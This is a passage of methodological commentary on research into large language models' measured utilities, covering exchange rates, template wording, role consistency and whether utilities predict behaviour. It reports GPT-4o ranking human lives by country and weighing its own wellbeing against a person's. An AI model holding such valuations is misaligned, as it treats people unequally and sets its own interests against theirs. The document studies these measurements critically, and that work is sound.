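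Exchange rates need more evidence than they have so far. In principle, a rate is a claim about order, because it marks where a model stops preferring one good to another. Researchers could measure it directly by offering one Japanese life against two American lives, then five, then ten, and recording where the choice switches. They would also have to check that the switching point stays the same under other wordings. Mazeika and colleagues instead calculated their rates from fitted curves, so their results also depend on the curves' shape.

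Some exchange rates are more sensitive to the template than others. There is no obvious reason for a phrase about the state of the world to favour one nationality, so it probably didn't create GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country. But it could easily affect how GPT-4o values its own wellbeing relative to a person's. A useful test would be to ask the same question with one template about the world, one about the model's own interests and one about what a government should do.

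Andrews recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions, since there is no reason to expect a model's answers in two different roles to agree. Fixing the role is sensible for checking whether an assistant is consistent in the role it will have. He would still count it as a failure if the model gave conflicting answers to the same problem described in different words. But a consistent score within one role can't support a claim about the model in every role, and the politicians' utilities suggest that such a claim would usually be false.

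The evidence about behaviour is mixed. The painting question comes close to an action, and fitted utilities predicted the answer more often than not. But in the writing tasks that Zhou and Ackerman set, utilities had no detectable effect on quality. They also compared features of the texts, such as length and vocabulary. When asked to make an effort, the models wrote longer texts with more unusual words, but none of the features differed reliably between outcomes that a model ranked high and those it ranked low. A more direct test of the claim would be to give a model control over something, such as a small budget, and see whether its spending brings about the outcomes it said it preferred.
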